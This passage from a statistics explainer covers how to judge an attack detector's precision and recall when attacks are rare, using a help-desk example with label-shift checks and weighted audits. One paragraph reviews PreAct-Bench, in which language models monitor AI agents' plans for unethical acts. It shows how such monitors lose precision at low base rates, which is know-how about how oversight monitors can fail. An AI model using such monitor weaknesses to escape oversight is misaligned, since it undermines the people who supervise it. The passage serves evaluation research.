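| 1% | 10% | 11.5 (9.5 to 14.2) | 67% (54% to 78%) |
| 1% | 30% | 15.1 (12.0 to 19.2) | 51% (39% to 63%) |

The lower limit for precision combines the lower limits for recall with the upper limits for false positives, and the upper limit does the reverse. These ranges are wider than true 95% intervals, because the measured rates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

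Precision in the test set is 250/292, or 86%, which is higher than any precision in the table. The detector easily meets the one-in-five target at a 1% base rate but misses it at 0.1% when there are many password requests. With few password requests, the result at 0.1% is uncertain. Solving the precision formula for π gives a break-even base rate of 0.12% with few password requests and 0.24% with many. The help desk can compare the break-even rate with what it later learns about attacks.

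*SITO* reports its results in nearly this form. Precision is 96% to 100% on its balanced English test sets, but its cautious estimates of precision range from 8% to 20% at a 1% base rate and from 50% to 73% at 10%. A platform would still need to find out its own base rate and mix of messages, and the paper recommends measuring false positives on the platform's own traffic. It also discloses that the detector's vendor had hired the company that paid for the study.

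*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict from the innocent-looking first steps of a plan that it will end in an unethical act. The paper explains the base-rate problem, but its analysis is less complete because it reports precision at only one base rate, 8%, and without uncertainty intervals. The 8% is the approximate share of malicious queries in chatbot traffic. The paper uses it as a proxy for how often AI agents misbehave, while acknowledging that the two rates differ.

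The choice of an 8% base rate affects the conclusions. The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. One open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, has a recall of 73.2% and a precision of 89.2%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Its precision would be about 49% at a 1% base rate and about 9% at a 0.1% base rate. It meets the precision requirement only if more than about 2.4% of plans are unethical.

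GPT-5.4 has a reported precision of 1.000 because it flagged no ethical plans. Even if it had flagged none of 1,000 independent ethical plans, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. Its precision could then be 95% at the 8% base rate and 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

### Checking live scores without labels

The calculations so far assume that the error rates from testing still hold. After a month, the company has scores for 50,000 new tickets but no labels. A shadow deployment would provide the same kind of data. If only the class proportions have changed, the distribution of the new scores must be a mixture of the test distributions for attacks and harmless tickets. The base-rate estimators for text classifiers use this to estimate the new base rate. The company can also check whether any base rate produces a mixture that fits the new scores. If none does, more than the class proportions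 has changed.

The detector flagged 475 tickets, or 0.95%. The company first assumes that password requests are 20% of harmless tickets, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.56% and an estimated base rate of 0.51%. The table shows how many tickets to expect in each score band under that assumption.

| Score | Ordinary tickets in testing | Password requests in testing | Attacks in testing | Predicted, 20% password requests | Predicted, 25% password requests | Observed |
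|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 90% | 50% | 2.5% | 40,798 | 39,849 | 39,870 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8% | 35% | 5% | 6,679 | 7,356 | 7,330 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.8% | 13% | 15% | 2,048 | 2,320 | 2,325 |
| Above 0.9 | 0.2% | 2% | 77.5% | 475 | 475 | 475 |

The company chose the base rate to match the top band, so only the other bands can show whether the prediction fits. With 20% password requests, the prediction for the lowest band is 928 tickets too high, about four times the standard error. Raising the share to 25% makes every band fit and lowers the estimated base rate to 0.39%. That estimate has a standard error of at least 0.14 percentage points, so it rules out little of the original range.

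*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) describes a formal test that also accounts for sampling error in the labelled data:

1. Calculate a statistic that measures how badly the new scores fit a mixture of the two class distributions.
2. Estimate the base rate from the new scores.
3. Simulate a labelled sample from the two class distributions, and an unlabelled sample from their mixture at that base rate.
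4. Calculate the same statistic for the simulated data, and repeat many times.
5. Report the share of simulations that fit at least as badly as the real data. A small share is evidence against label shift.

This is different from testing whether the old and new scores have the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses such a test, for example Kolmogorov–Smirnov, to detect a change in class proportions. It assumes that the class-conditional distributions have stayed the same, so finding a difference in the scores is not evidence for that assumption.

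When attacks are rare, the mixture check has little power to detect a change in them. The observed scores fit a base rate of 0.39% with the tested recall of 77.5%, but they would fit about as well if the base rate were 0.61% and recall had fallen to 50%. The second case would put roughly 110 more missed attacks in the lower three bands, too few to distinguish from noise when the standard errors there are between 135 and 235 tickets. The check also cannot detect attacks that score exactly like ordinary tickets.

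A new kind of harmless ticket can also look like an increase in attacks. If a new payroll system led to 150 harmless tickets with scores above 0.9, the calculation would count them as about 195 extra attacks. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states the general requirement that the class distributions be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, different class proportions can produce identical data.

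Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that without an assumption linking the old and new populations, even unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot determine how the scores are distributed within each class. Suppose a help desk receives a group of tickets requesting a phone number update. They might all come from employees or all from attackers, and if the wording is the same in both cases, the scores are too. Recall would differ between the two cases, but no test on unlabelled tickets could tell them apart.

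### Auditing the tickets that were not flagged

The help desk reads all 475 flagged tickets and finds 150 attacks, so precision is 32%, which meets the target. Measuring recall also requires reading some of the 49,525 unflagged tickets.

Suppose 150 of those are attacks, so true recall is 50%. A uniform random sample of 1,000 would contain about three attacks. By chance, it might contain one or six, and the help desk would then estimate recall at 75% or 34%.

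The help desk finds more of the missed attacks by reading a larger share of the high-scoring tickets. To correct for this uneven sampling, it weights each ticket it reads by one over the ticket's probability of selection. For example, it reads 400 of the 2,325 tickets in the 0.5 to 0.9 band, so each attack it finds there counts as about 5.8 attacks.

| Score | Unflagged tickets | Tickets read | Weight | Attacks found | Estimated missed attacks |
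|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 39,870 | 300 | 133 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 7,330 | 300 | 24.4 | 2 | 49 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,325 | 400 | 5.8 | 19 | 110 |

The estimated total is 159 missed attacks, which gives a recall of 150/309, or 49%, and a base rate of 0.62%. The standard error of the total is about 41, so recall is probably between 40% and 65%, well below the 77.5% from testing, a drop that the mixture check did not detect.

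If the 150 missed attacks were split 5, 35 and 110 between the bands, a uniform sample would need about 3,400 tickets to be as precise as these 1,000. In the best allocation, the number of tickets read from each band is proportional to the band's size times the square root of its attack rate. This requires guessing the rates, but a poor guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Skipping a band would bias the estimate, because weighting can't correct for tickets that had no chance of being selected.

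The lowest band is still a weak point. Finding no attacks among 300 tickets leaves an upper limit of 1% on the attack rate, or about 400 attacks in the whole band, and that many would lower recall to 21%. Lowering the limit to 40 attacks would require reading 3,000 tickets and finding no attacks. Labelling mistakes also matter most in this band, because wrongly marking one harmless ticket as an attack adds 133 attacks to the estimate.

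An audit needs many labelled attacks if it has to measure more than recall, such as the whole distribution of attack scores. Han and colleagues show that collecting them from an unsorted stream takes more work when the class is rare. At a base rate of 0.62%, the help desk would have to read about 16,000 randomly chosen tickets to find 100 attacks.

### Reweighting, retraining or new data

The company can reweight its existing results from all 7,800 test tickets to any base rate and any mix of the four tested kinds. If every attack were tailored, for example, recall would be 60%. The company can also use the saved scores to see how another threshold would have performed, but it should confirm a new threshold on fresh tickets.

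To find out whether a different class ratio in training would help, the company has to train another version and compare the two versions at equal false-positive rates, as with the Android detectors. It cannot learn this from saved scores.

Suppose the current detector catches 250 of the 300 test attacks and the retrained one catches 240. They disagree on 30 attacks: only the current detector catches 20 of these, and only the retrained one catches the other 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so the test gives little reason to prefer either.

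If a test never included a certain kind of ticket, neither reweighting nor retraining will show the detector's error rate on it. The help desk reads the 21 missed attacks from the audit and finds that many of the senders posed as outside contractors, while no sender in the 300 test attacks did. The company's security staff write 100 such attacks, and the detector catches 30. If such attacks make up half of the total, and scripted and tailored attacks make up a quarter each, overall recall is 54%, which is consistent with the audit.
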